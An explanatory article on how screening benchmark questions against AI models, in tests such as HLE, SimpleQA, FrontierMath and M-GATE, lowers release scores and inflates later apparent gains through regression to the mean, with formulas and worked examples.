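OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the question writers screened them. For each question, the writer looked at answers from four OpenAI models and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. The writer could continue with the question if at least one answer was incorrect, and otherwise had to write a new one.

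For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one version with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, to make the questions slightly easier. This worked because a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 was enough for a question to be accepted, even if the three versions of GPT-4 answered it correctly.

SimpleQA's condition is much weaker than HLE's. Suppose that each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. There is a 59% chance that at least one of four models gets it wrong, which is enough to pass SimpleQA's screen, but less than a one in 10,000 chance that all six models on the HLE panel do. The release scores on SimpleQA were accordingly higher, at 38.2% for GPT-4o and 42.7% for o1-preview, although questions about obscure facts and graduate-level questions may also differ in difficulty for other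 reasons.

To check whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4o, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which had no part in the screening. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9% right, and the researchers concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models generally. The check is sensible, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions each attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The screening may have lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's, but this gap doesn't prove it, because Claude may have skipped questions it would have got wrong.

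The option to decline also affects the screen. A question that all four models declined to answer did not qualify, because none of them had answered incorrectly. The screen therefore favoured questions that some OpenAI model answers wrongly instead of declining. Wei and colleagues used SimpleQA to study whether models "know what they know", and found that they consistently overstate their confidence. As with HLE, the selection biases the result toward overconfidence.

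### FrontierMath

A very low score at release does not always mean that the builders screened questions against models. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and specialists typically need hours or days to solve one. According to the announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. Expert mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

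The announced rules for FrontierMath problems do not require that a model fail them. Besiroglu and colleagues gave six leading models ample time to think and let them run Python code, and none solved more than 2%. Unless the announcement left out a rule, the scores are not low because problems were chosen for defeating those models. Wrong answer keys may explain some of the low scores, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

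In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not solve. That May, thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley trying to write such problems and produced ten.

Epoch AI wrote on its page for the meeting that participants would work together on versions of their problems "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies". When awarding the prize for the best problem, the judges would also consider how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a participant emphasizes the mathematics more. He describes the task as inventing problems that a professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced colleague, and whose answer is an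 exact number of at least 20 digits.

None of these accounts settles whether a problem that o4-mini solved could still enter the test. The payment gave writers a strong reason to submit problems that o4-mini failed, which may have had much the same effect as a rule excluding those it solved. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini had the best score on Tier 4, at 6.3%, while most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the number of private problems as 48, so 6.3% is three problems. o4-mini may have failed these three earlier and solved them on a new try, or it may never have failed them.

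So the model that the writers were paid to beat scored highest, as BERT-Large had on HellaSwag. It was probably well ahead of the others to begin with.

### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of over 200 language tasks, each a set of questions, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 of them. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the criteria for choosing the 23, most of which were practical. A task had to have at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, a human score for comparison and answers that were easy to mark. The builders also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

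Because whole tasks were selected, the kept tasks still contain questions that models answer correctly, and scores can be well above zero. Luck also affects selection less than it does on HLE, where a single lucky answer from one model could be enough to exclude a question. A model's score on 103 questions has a standard error of at most five points, so luck decides whether a task is kept only when the model's score was close to the raters'.

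Selecting tasks by model scores can make a finding circular. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* mentions that many leading models could not beat the average human rater on BIG-Bench Hard when asked directly. The benchmark's builders had chosen tasks on which models did not beat that rater, so the result was guaranteed for any model whose scores they used in the selection.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes a later set, also with 23 tasks, whose builders adjusted the difficulty until two reference models scored below 70%. Most other models also scored below 70%, but o3-mini on its strongest setting exceeded that level on four tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on three. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% overall and the best reasoning model 44.8%.

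Both overall scores are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst tasks. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The averaging method therefore contributes to the low overall scores, along with the difficulty and the selection.

### The screens compared

| Test | Who or what had to fail | Number of tries | Was the release score from a fresh run? |
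|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | The whole model panel on exact-answer questions; roughly all but one model on multiple choice | Six models on text questions and four on image questions; writers could revise and try again | Yes (GPT-4o 2.7%, o1 8.0%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Most of the non-experts, while both experts had to be right | No model tries in the selection rule | Does not apply, as no model had to fail (GPT-4 39%) |
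| SimpleQA | At least one of four OpenAI models | Four answers per question | Yes (GPT-4o 38.2%) |
| FrontierMath, 2024 release | Nobody, according to the announcement | None required | Does not apply (best model under 2%) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | o4-mini, for the writer to be paid; unclear whether also for entry | Not stated | Probably (o4-mini 6.3%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The best reported model, which could not have beaten the average human rater | One comparison per task, over at least 103 examples | Unclear; scores reported earlier decided the selection |

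## Regression to the mean and gains without a better model

When Phan and colleagues ran o1 on the finished HLE test, it got 8.0% of the questions right, although it had failed nearly all of them during screening and had not been improved since.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A model that gets a question right half the time may still fail it in the one run that decides whether the question stays in the test set. The test set therefore includes some questions the model can sometimes answer, along with those it can't answer at all. When the same model takes the test again, it gets some of the questions it failed before right.

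### What the term means

According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a review in an epidemiology journal, this effect "can make natural variation in repeated data look like real change". It occurs because the measurement after an unusually high or low one tends to be closer to the average. Suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of a thousand people and calls back the fifty with the highest readings. Some always have high blood pressure, and others just happened to have a high reading that day. The group's average will fall at the second visit even if nobody gets treatment. The review adds that the effect is more noticeable when the measurements are noisy and when the follow-up covers only people selected by their first reading. A screened test is this kind of follow-up, since it contains only items that a model failed the first time.

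The name goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. His paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of about 930 adults with the average height of their parents. Children of unusually tall or short parents were also taller or shorter than average, but only by two-thirds as much. If the parents were three inches above average, the children were about two inches above.

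Galton thought that children inherit partly from more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary. But the same data also showed the reverse, with the parents of unusually tall men closer to average than their sons. Galton explained that people of ordinary height are far more common, so an exceptionally tall man is more likely to be the unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. No force pulls heights toward the average in either direction. As *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* points out, the effect doesn't require measurement error. It appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. For a benchmark, these can be two runs of one model or one run each of two models.

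*Scientific Misunderstanding* objects to using "regression to the mean" as an explanation, and quotes an older warning that saying scores changed "because of regression" tells us only that they changed. The objection is fair, because regression to the mean is a pattern, and an explanation has to say what varied. For screened tests, at least three sources of variation could be responsible: a model's answers vary from run to run, its success can depend on how the writer happened to phrase a question, and different models fail different questions.

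### Two formulas

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which is worked out here rather than taken from a source.

The builders run the screening model once on each item in a pool and keep the items it fails. Let p be the chance that the screening model answers a particular item correctly in one run. This chance differs between items, and its average over the pool, m, is the model's expected score on the pool. For a successor, meaning any later model, let q be the chance of answering a particular item correctly and n the average of q over the pool.

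1. An item stays in the test with probability 1 − p. In a pool of N items, the expected number kept is therefore N(1 − m).
2. The successor answers an item correctly with probability q. The chance that an item both stays and gets a right answer from the successor is (1 − p)q. Added up over the pool, this comes to N(n − mean of pq).
3. Dividing the right answers by the number of items kept gives (n − mean of pq) / (1 − m).
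4. The covariance of p and q, written Cov(p, q), measures how far the two models find the same items easy. It equals the mean of pq minus mn. Substituting it gives the first formula:

successor's score on the kept set = n − Cov(p, q) / (1 − m)

To get the re-run baseline, replace the successor with the screening model itself. Then q equals p and n equals m. The covariance of p with itself is its variance, Var(p), which measures how much p differs between items:

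re-run baseline = m − Var(p) / (1 − m)

Both formulas give expected values for a large pool. They assume that a model's luck in one run is independent of its luck in the next and of other models' luck.

Two extreme cases illustrate the second formula. If the screening model always answers some items correctly and never answers the others correctly, every p is 1 or 0. The variance is at its maximum, m(1 − m), and the re-run baseline is zero. If instead every item has the same p, say 0.6, the variance is zero and the re-run baseline is 60%. In that case, chance alone determined which items the model failed, so the kept set is no harder than the pool.

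Real pools lie in between. The re-run baseline is above zero only because of items that the model sometimes answers and sometimes doesn't.

### A worked pool

Suppose the pool has 1,000 items. The screening model always gets 500 of them right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the remaining 300 right. Its successor also always gets the 500 right, but it gets the 200 right three times out of four and the 300 one time in five.

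| Items in the pool | p | q | Expected number kept | Right answers, screening model re-run | Right answers, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.2 | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| **1,000** | **m = 0.60** | **n = 0.71** | **400** | **50 (12.5%)** | **135 (33.75%)** |

The formulas give the same results. The variance of p is 0.19, so the re-run baseline is 0.60 − 0.19/0.40 = 0.125. The covariance of p and q is 0.149, so the successor's score is 0.71 − 0.149/0.40 = 0.3375.

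On the pool, the successor improves from 60% to 71%, a gain of 11 points. On the kept set, the screening run recorded a score of zero by construction, and the successor scores 33.75%. The apparent gain is about three times as large, and it has three parts:

- 12.5 points are regression to the mean. The screening model would have gained these by taking the test again.
- 11 points are the successor's gain on the pool.
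- 10.25 points come from concentration. The successor improved only on items that the screening model sometimes or always failed, and these make up a larger share of the kept set than of the pool.

Unlike regression, concentration reflects a real improvement, because the successor does answer these items correctly more often. But the improvement looks larger because the builders discarded the 500 items that both models always answer correctly. The successor gives 110 more right answers on the pool, and 85 of them are on the 400 kept items, which raises the score on those items by 21.25 points.

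### Counting from zero and counting from a re-run

A successor's gain on the kept items, measured from the screening model's recorded zero, is never smaller than its gain on the whole pool. Suppose the screening model answers D of the pool's N items correctly during the screening run, and the builders discard those D items and keep the other K. If a successor answers S items in the pool correctly, at most D of those are discarded items, so at least S − D are kept ones. Its gain is therefore (S − D)/N on the pool and at least (S − D)/K on the kept items. When S is at least D, the gain on the kept items is at least as large as the gain on the pool, because K can't be larger than N. If S is smaller than D, the gain on the pool is negative, but the gain on the kept items is still at least zero.

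In the worked pool, S − D is 110 and K is 400, so the successor had to score at least 27.5% on the kept set. It scores higher because it fails about 25 discarded items that the screening model had answered correctly by luck. Those failures don't count against it, because the items are no longer in the test.

Counting from the re-run baseline gives no such guarantee. Suppose a different pool has 500 items that the screening model answers correctly 90% of the time and 500 that it never does. A successor always gets the first 500 right and the rest wrong, so the score on the pool rises from 45% to 50%. The kept set contains about 50 of the easier items and all 500 of the harder ones. A re-run of the screening model gets about 45 of these 550 right, or 8.2%, and the successor gets 50, or 9.1%. The gain is 5 points on the pool but only 0.9 on the kept set, because the screen removed most of the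 items on which the successor improved.

The gain over the re-run baseline can therefore overestimate or underestimate the pool gain, depending on where the successor improved. The gain over the re-run baseline minus the pool gain is −Cov(p, q − p)/(1 − m). This is positive if the successor improved most on items the screening model usually got wrong, and negative if it improved most on items the screening model usually got right. The first case seems more common, since a model can't improve on items it already gets right every time. But some items may remain too hard for several generations of models.

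### Stricter and looser screens

The re-run baseline falls if builders require more than one failure before they keep an item, and rises if they let writers try more than once to produce a failure.

If a question must fail three separate runs, it gets in with probability (1 − p)³. A question that the model answers half the time then has only a one in eight chance, so fewer questions get in through unlucky failures. If instead a writer may try three versions of a question, and the test takes the first one that the model fails, the question gets in with probability 1 − p³, assuming the model has the same chance on each version. A question that the model answers half the time then has a seven in eight chance of getting in, even though the writer has not made it any harder.

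Here are the results for the first pool, with the same successor:

| Rule | Items kept | Re-run baseline | Successor's score | Successor's lead over the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed run | 400 | 12.5% | 33.75% | 21.25 points |
| Three failed runs out of three | 325 | 3.8% | 24.2% | 20.4 points |
| At least one failure in three equivalent tries | 475 | 18.4% | 40.3% | 21.8 points |

The screening model's recorded score is zero under all three rules. Measured from zero, the same successor appears to gain between 24 and 40 points, depending on the rule. Its lead over the screening model's re-run score hardly varies between rules in this example.

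More tries can let in questions that are easy for the model. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a writer with ten equivalent tries has about a 65% chance of getting at least one failure. The model will usually answer the accepted question correctly when it sees it again. But writers often revise a question to make it harder, which lowers the model's chance of answering correctly and makes the failure less of a fluke. Readers can't tell from the number of tries alone how much of the failure was due to the revision and how much to luck.

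A panel of several models is also less strict than it looks. Suppose o1 can answer a certain question half the time and the other five models on HLE's panel can never answer it. The question passes whenever o1 fails, so its chance of passing is 50%, the same as with a single run of o1. If o1 had to fail six runs instead, the question would pass less than 2% of the time.

Builders could also filter the finished test again by removing the questions the model answered correctly in the re-run. HLE's builders decided against this. In the worked example, a second filter would remove about 50 questions and bring the recorded score back to zero, but the model would score about 7% on the next run. Each further round requires another run and leaves fewer questions that passed the filter by chance.

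### Temperature and wording

Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Every p would then be either 0 or 1, and the re-run baseline would be zero. Builders might therefore try to avoid regression to the mean by screening at temperature 0.

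Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a model's output repeatable. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT, at that setting, wrote code that differed in meaning between identical requests. The three OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested don't accept a temperature setting.

Even if the screening model always gave the same answer to the same wording, luck in the choice of wording would remain. Take the 200 items that the model answers correctly half the time, and suppose instead that its answer to any one phrasing never changes, but that it gets half of the equally good phrasings of each question right. The writer happens to choose one phrasing of each question. The model fails the chosen phrasing for about 100 of the 200 questions, and those questions enter the test.

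Running exactly the same text again gives the same wrong answers, so the model scores 0%. If someone rewords the questions without making them easier, it scores 12.5%. A successor with the same overall ability that fails on different phrasings would also score 12.5% on the original text. The regression then appears in the successor's score, where it looks like progress, rather than in the re-run baseline.

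The second round of Adversarial NLI is close to a real example. RoBERTa could score above zero on it because its several copies, though about equally able, failed on different sentences.

Xu and Wu also cite a study in which versions of GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Wording can therefore affect the result, although the study found a consistent drop rather than the random variation in the example. To measure how much chance differences in wording affected a particular test, its builders would need to reword a sample of the kept items and run the screening model on them.

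### How often answers change between runs

The size of the regression depends on how many items a model answers correctly only some of the time. To measure this, Xu and Wu ran a pilot with 30 items from each of several public tests, testing GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ten times each on every item. They counted the items on which at least one model had a success rate between 10% and 90%.

| Test | Share of items with an in-between success rate |
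|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 43% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 57% |
| Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | 70% |

These figures are rough because each test has only 30 items, and the share for any single model is probably lower because one model out of three was enough for an item to count. The differences between tests are still large enough to matter. Screening a pool like MMLU-Pro would mostly keep questions that models fail consistently, while screening one like Omni-MATH hard could keep many that they failed by chance.

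Models also differ in how consistently they solve the same problems. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave several models the same 25 mechanics problems three times. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time, so its result on eight problems in a one-run screen would have depended on the run.

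For their main experiment, Xu and Wu ran each model 50 times on 900 items from SuperGPQA, Omni-MATH hard and IFBench. They also drew one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item, to see what a single run would have shown. Xu and Wu did not screen the items with these single answers, but the answers can be used to estimate what such a screen would have done.

Over all 50 runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 63.9% on the 900 items and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 63.0%. In the single draw, 59 items went from wrong to right and 76 from right to wrong. GPT-5.5 would have failed about 325 items in a typical run. A test made of those failures would have contained all 59 items Sol gained and none of the 76 it lost, and Sol would have scored about 18% on it. If the builders had recorded GPT-5.5's score as zero, their chart would have shown an 18-point gain, even though Sol was about a point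 worse on the full set.

Luck accounts for only part of this. Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models and found 221 items that went from wrong to right in single draws. Over the full 50 runs, the newer model was reliably better on 120 of these items, practically equal on 25, and reliably worse on 10, while the other 66 were unclear. So at least 35 of the apparent improvements were flukes, but many of the others were real gains on particular items. On the full set, real losses on other items offset these gains. The screen hides those losses because it removes the items the older model answered correctly.

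Another run of GPT-5.5 would have shown how much of the 18% was due to variation in its own answers, but not how much came from Sol being good at different things. The first formula includes both effects, because a successor with different strengths has a lower covariance with the screening model and so scores higher on the kept set. In the worked pool, a successor whose strengths were unrelated to the screening model's would have a covariance of zero and would score as well on the kept set as on the pool, even if it were no better overall.

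These estimates are probably higher than they would be for most tests, because Xu and Wu picked the candidates with the most in-between items in each category.

### Selection noise in ImageNet

Image recognition offers a well-measured case of a benchmark distorted by selection on a noisy measurement. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels such as "goldfish" or "throne". An earlier team built a second version, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. One possible explanation was that they had become too specialised to the original test.

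*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the drop came from how the images were selected. The builders of ImageNet-v2 had shown each candidate photograph from Flickr to about ten crowd workers. The share who agreed that a photograph matched its label, called its selection frequency, measured how clear the photograph was. They then chose photographs so that these shares matched those of the original test images.

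However, the shares were noisy because each came from only ten workers. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a check for clarity, unlike the Flickr candidates, many of which were unclear. An unclear candidate could still get a high share if its ten workers happened to be generous. Among photographs with a share of 75%, those from Flickr were therefore more likely than those from ImageNet to be unclear images that had been lucky. This is the same effect Galton described in tall men and their parents.

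Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The results of those ten flips can't distinguish these coins from rigged ones, but flipping them again can. Similarly, the builders can't tell from a screening run how many of its failures were bad luck, so they need a fresh run.

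Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers to judge each photograph. In the original data, the average share of workers who said a photograph matched its label was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2. In the new data, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNet-v2 went from slightly clearer than ImageNet to noticeably less clear. The team had screened its workers more carefully, which probably explains why both averages rose, but the workers could not tell which version a photograph came from.

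They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the two sets had been equally clear. Reweighting the photographs by the new shares reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. That estimate still contained some noise, since even 40 workers give an imperfect measurement. A standard statistical correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. These last two steps depend on modelling assumptions, but reweighting alone explains about half of the original gap.

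The original data also fit this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with only five workers per photograph, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise was causing it. In another check, they selected photographs using five workers' judgments and measured the average share using the remaining workers' judgments. The five had overestimated it by 2 to 3 points.

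Luck made the photographs selected for ImageNet-v2 look clearer than they were, so classifiers did worse than expected. The same mechanism leads models to do better later on a test screened against a model, because luck makes the selected questions look harder than they are. Engstrom and colleagues measured noise in people's judgments, so their figures don't show how large the effect is when questions are kept because a language model failed them.

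### Screening on some items and testing on others

Test builders who can produce more questions of the same kind can avoid regression to the mean by screening on one batch and publishing another. Yang and Wang did this for their mechanics problems. A program generated the problems in families, such as beams on a bed or spinning turbine disks, and could produce new ones in a family by changing the numbers.

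To choose the problem families, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5 on three development problems from each candidate. They kept a family if the model's answers were off by more than 1% on at least two of the three problems and by more than 5% on at least one. Four families passed, and the researchers dropped another because Sonnet 5 had solved it. The published test used new problems from those four and from a fifth family developed in later trial runs.

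Sonnet 5 could have solved at most four of the 12 development problems in the families that passed, or 33%. It solved 13 of the 25 new problems, or 52%. Regression to the mean would produce a rise like this, because luck affects which families pass as well as which items pass. Even if Sonnet 5 could solve 70% of the problems in a family, it would have about a 22% chance of missing at least two of three. But 12 problems are too few to measure the effect, and the fifth family was not selected by the same screen.

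None of the 25 problems was selected because Sonnet 5 had failed it, so the 52% is a fair estimate of how well the model does on these families. But Yang and Wang chose most of the families because Sonnet 5 was weak on them, so the new problems are still concentrated on its weaknesses. They acknowledge that "New draws do not undo the model-informed choice of families". Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 24 of the 25, and Yang and Wang point out that the choice of families favours a large gap between the two models' solving scores.

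They also had an easier set of 52 problems, which they selected using a measure of difficulty that didn't use any model's answers. Sonnet 5 solved at least 45 of them. Selecting problems this way can't cause regression to the mean in a model's score, but it may not find problems that are hard for models.

Most builders of expert question sets can't use this method. A mathematician who has written one original problem can't generate fifty equivalent ones by changing the numbers. For those tests, the practical option is to run the screening model again on the finished set.

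### When the effect enters a published trend

Regression to the mean caused by variation in a model's answers inflates a published gain only if the starting score comes from the screening run. If the builders of the worked pool report the screening model's score as 0% and the successor's as 33.75%, 12.5 points of the reported gain are regression. If they run the screening model again and report 12.5%, the gain is 21.25 points. This is still almost twice the gain on the whole pool, but none of the excess comes from the screening model's bad luck in the original run.

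HLE's release scores came from a fresh run, so o1's 8.0% already includes this regression, and none of a later model's gain over 8.0% comes from it. The same is true of SimpleQA, where the screening models' published scores also came from a new run. The first gains on these tests can still look large for other reasons, including concentration and chance effects of question wording.

Readers can also compare a new score with a recorded zero that isn't on a chart. If an announcement says the best models failed every question in a new test, and a news report six months later says a new model answers a third of them correctly, readers will assume that the whole third is progress. To judge how much of it is, they would need to know what the old models score on a second try.

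That second try should take place soon after the screening, because a model may change while keeping the same name. Yang and Wang also tested whether models would reject physically impossible mechanics problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 such problems in three runs. In a second round, begun about a day after the first with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers varied more than the first three runs had suggested.

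## How far screening lowers scores, and for which models

Measuring how much screening lowers scores requires running the same models on the questions before and after screening. Builders of expert question sets rarely publish scores for the unscreened questions. Phang and colleagues obtained both sets of scores by taking four language tests whose builders had not screened them against a model, then screening each test with 18 models in turn.

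### Screening four ordinary tests

SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) test natural language inference. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test common sense with multiple-choice questions. Most of the 18 models were of the same type as BERT and RoBERTa, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Versions of DeBERTa, a later model of this type, performed best.

Phang and colleagues screened with AFLite but changed one step. WinoGrande had filtered all its questions before dividing them into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues instead trained the simple classifiers only on training questions, then discarded every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers answered correctly. They set no limit on how many questions a round could discard, and in most cases the first round alone removed more than half of the test.

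The models that took the filtered tests had been trained separately from the copies that did the screening. They had trained on the full training data, while the screening copies for MNLI and SNLI had trained on only a tenth of it.

| Test | Scores before filtering, weakest to strongest model | Scores after filtering with the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 60.2% to 90.8% | about 35% to 45% |
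| SNLI | 73.4% to 93.1% | about 35% to 45% |
| Cosmos QA | 41.6% to 87.6% | most models still far above chance |
| SocialIQA | 42.4% to 81.2% | most models still far above chance |

On the full MNLI test, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. On the questions kept after screening with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about 33%. The kept questions can have made up no more than about a sixth of the full test, because the strongest model failed 9.2% of the full test and at least 55% of the kept questions.

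Stronger screening models lowered scores further on all four tests, but the drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues suggest that these two tests were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers could identify fewer easy questions. They also used different filter settings for these two tests because the datasets were smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

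### Changes in the ranking

Screening lowered some models' scores more than others, and the order of the 18 models changed depending on which model had done the screening. This makes the kept set unreliable for comparing models. On MNLI and SNLI, screening with a strong model changed the order greatly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

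Much of the change in ranking is probably noise. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues point out that a strong enough screen would leave only questions on which every model performs at chance, making the ranking random.

Nearly every model fell in the ranking when it took a test that a copy of the same base model had screened. Most fell by several places, and none rose. A model at the top can only fall, so some of those drops could be chance. But chance doesn't explain the overall pattern, because it should have moved models in the middle up about as often as down. The screening copy and the tested copy had different amounts of training on the task but shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. This was apparently enough to give them many of the same weaknesses.

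Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Adversarial NLI with models trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On the first round's questions, about half of the models performed at chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. On the later rounds' questions, most models except the largest DeBERTa models performed at chance. RoBERTa-Large, the model used to screen those questions, scored well below chance.

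RoBERTa-Large did worse than guessing because the writers had found sentences that led an earlier copy of it to a wrong answer, and the new copy often gave the same wrong answer. The copies that Nie and colleagues used for screening had also trained on questions from the earlier rounds, so the weakness persisted even though the training data differed.

There is less evidence on questions written by people than on AFLite. Only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as screening models for such sets, and Phang and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions from those two. They also tested AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions written against three models of increasing strength. Every model tended to score lower as the screening model got stronger, and the screening models' own scores appeared to fall slightly more than the others'.

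### Sentences written to fool a panel

These models are now old, and researchers had to train them separately for each test. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides evidence on recent chatbots. In part of the benchmark, models judge whether a sentence contains a grammatical error, in each of 30 languages from English to Fijian and Dzongkha.

Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences. Some contained an error that the linguists hoped models would miss, and others were correct but likely to look wrong to a model. One Finnish sentence, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, and three of the five models on the screening panel accepted it.

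The panel consisted of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A web app showed the linguists which of these models got each sentence wrong. A sentence qualified only if at least two models got it wrong, and the linguists earned money only for qualifying sentences. Two other linguists then checked each one, and about 83% passed. Burkert and colleagues kept 100 of the 110 to 140 valid sentences in each language, 50 with errors and 50 without, preferring those that the most panel models got wrong.

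They deliberately left the developers' flagship models off the panel. They argue that screening against the strongest models would fit the test to those models' particular weaknesses and make it look harder than it is.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of faulty sentences a model flags and FN the number it misses. Let TN be the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. Then:

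MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the model does no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. Suppose a model flags 39 of the 50 faulty sentences and accepts 29 of the 50 correct ones. Its accuracy is 68%, and its MCC is (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.37. On a balanced test, if a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

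Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 53 models, at 0.36. The median was −0.02, and 29 models were at or below chance even in their best configuration.

### Two ends of one pool

Burkert and colleagues then ran five model configurations on 541 sentences that linguists had written and checked but that were not in the test.

| Model | MCC on the 541 other sentences | MCC on the test |
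|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

This shows that the models can recognise many grammatical errors, but it overstates the effect of screening. The paper describes the 541 sentences as "typical errors" with no adversarial selection. According to its appendix, however, they were limited to sentences that had fooled at most one panel model, so they were selected for being easy. They also may not be typical of everyday writing, since the linguists' job was to write sentences that fool models.

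The same linguists wrote both sets under the same instructions, colleagues checked both in the same way, and the models saw the same prompt. The main difference is that one set was drawn from the harder candidates and the other from the easier ones.

Dividing the sentences by the number of panel models they fooled gives a more detailed picture.

| Panel models fooled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Median model |
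|---|---|---|---|
| None or one (the 541 sentences) | 0.94 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Two | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Three | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Four or five | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The exact values are not comparable across groups because the groups contain different proportions of faulty sentences, but the trend is clear. Claude Fable 5 provides the stronger evidence because the panel included no models from its developer, Anthropic, and it still did much worse on sentences that more panel models got wrong.

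Screening lowered the scores by an unknown amount compared with all the sentences the linguists tried. The final choice of 100 sentences from the valid candidates can't have lowered them much. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 68% of the chosen sentences correctly, and even if it had judged every rejected candidate correctly, its accuracy on all the candidates would have been between 71% and 77%. Most of the selection probably happened while the linguists were writing, because they had little reason to submit a sentence that every model judged correctly.

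### The penalty for the panel's relatives

The models on the panel did badly on the finished test, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.23. Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.31, GPT-4o −0.24 and DeepSeek V3.1 −0.19. Grok 4.1 Fast has no published score.

To test whether screening also lowered the scores of other models from the panel's developers, Burkert and colleagues removed one developer's influence at a time. To remove Meta's, for example, they kept only the sentences that at least two of the four panel models from other developers got wrong, so every sentence qualified without counting Llama 4 Maverick's failure. They re-scored all the models on this subset and compared the change in the Meta models' average with the change in the other models' average.

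| Developer | Model on the panel | Change in MCC relative to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.07 |
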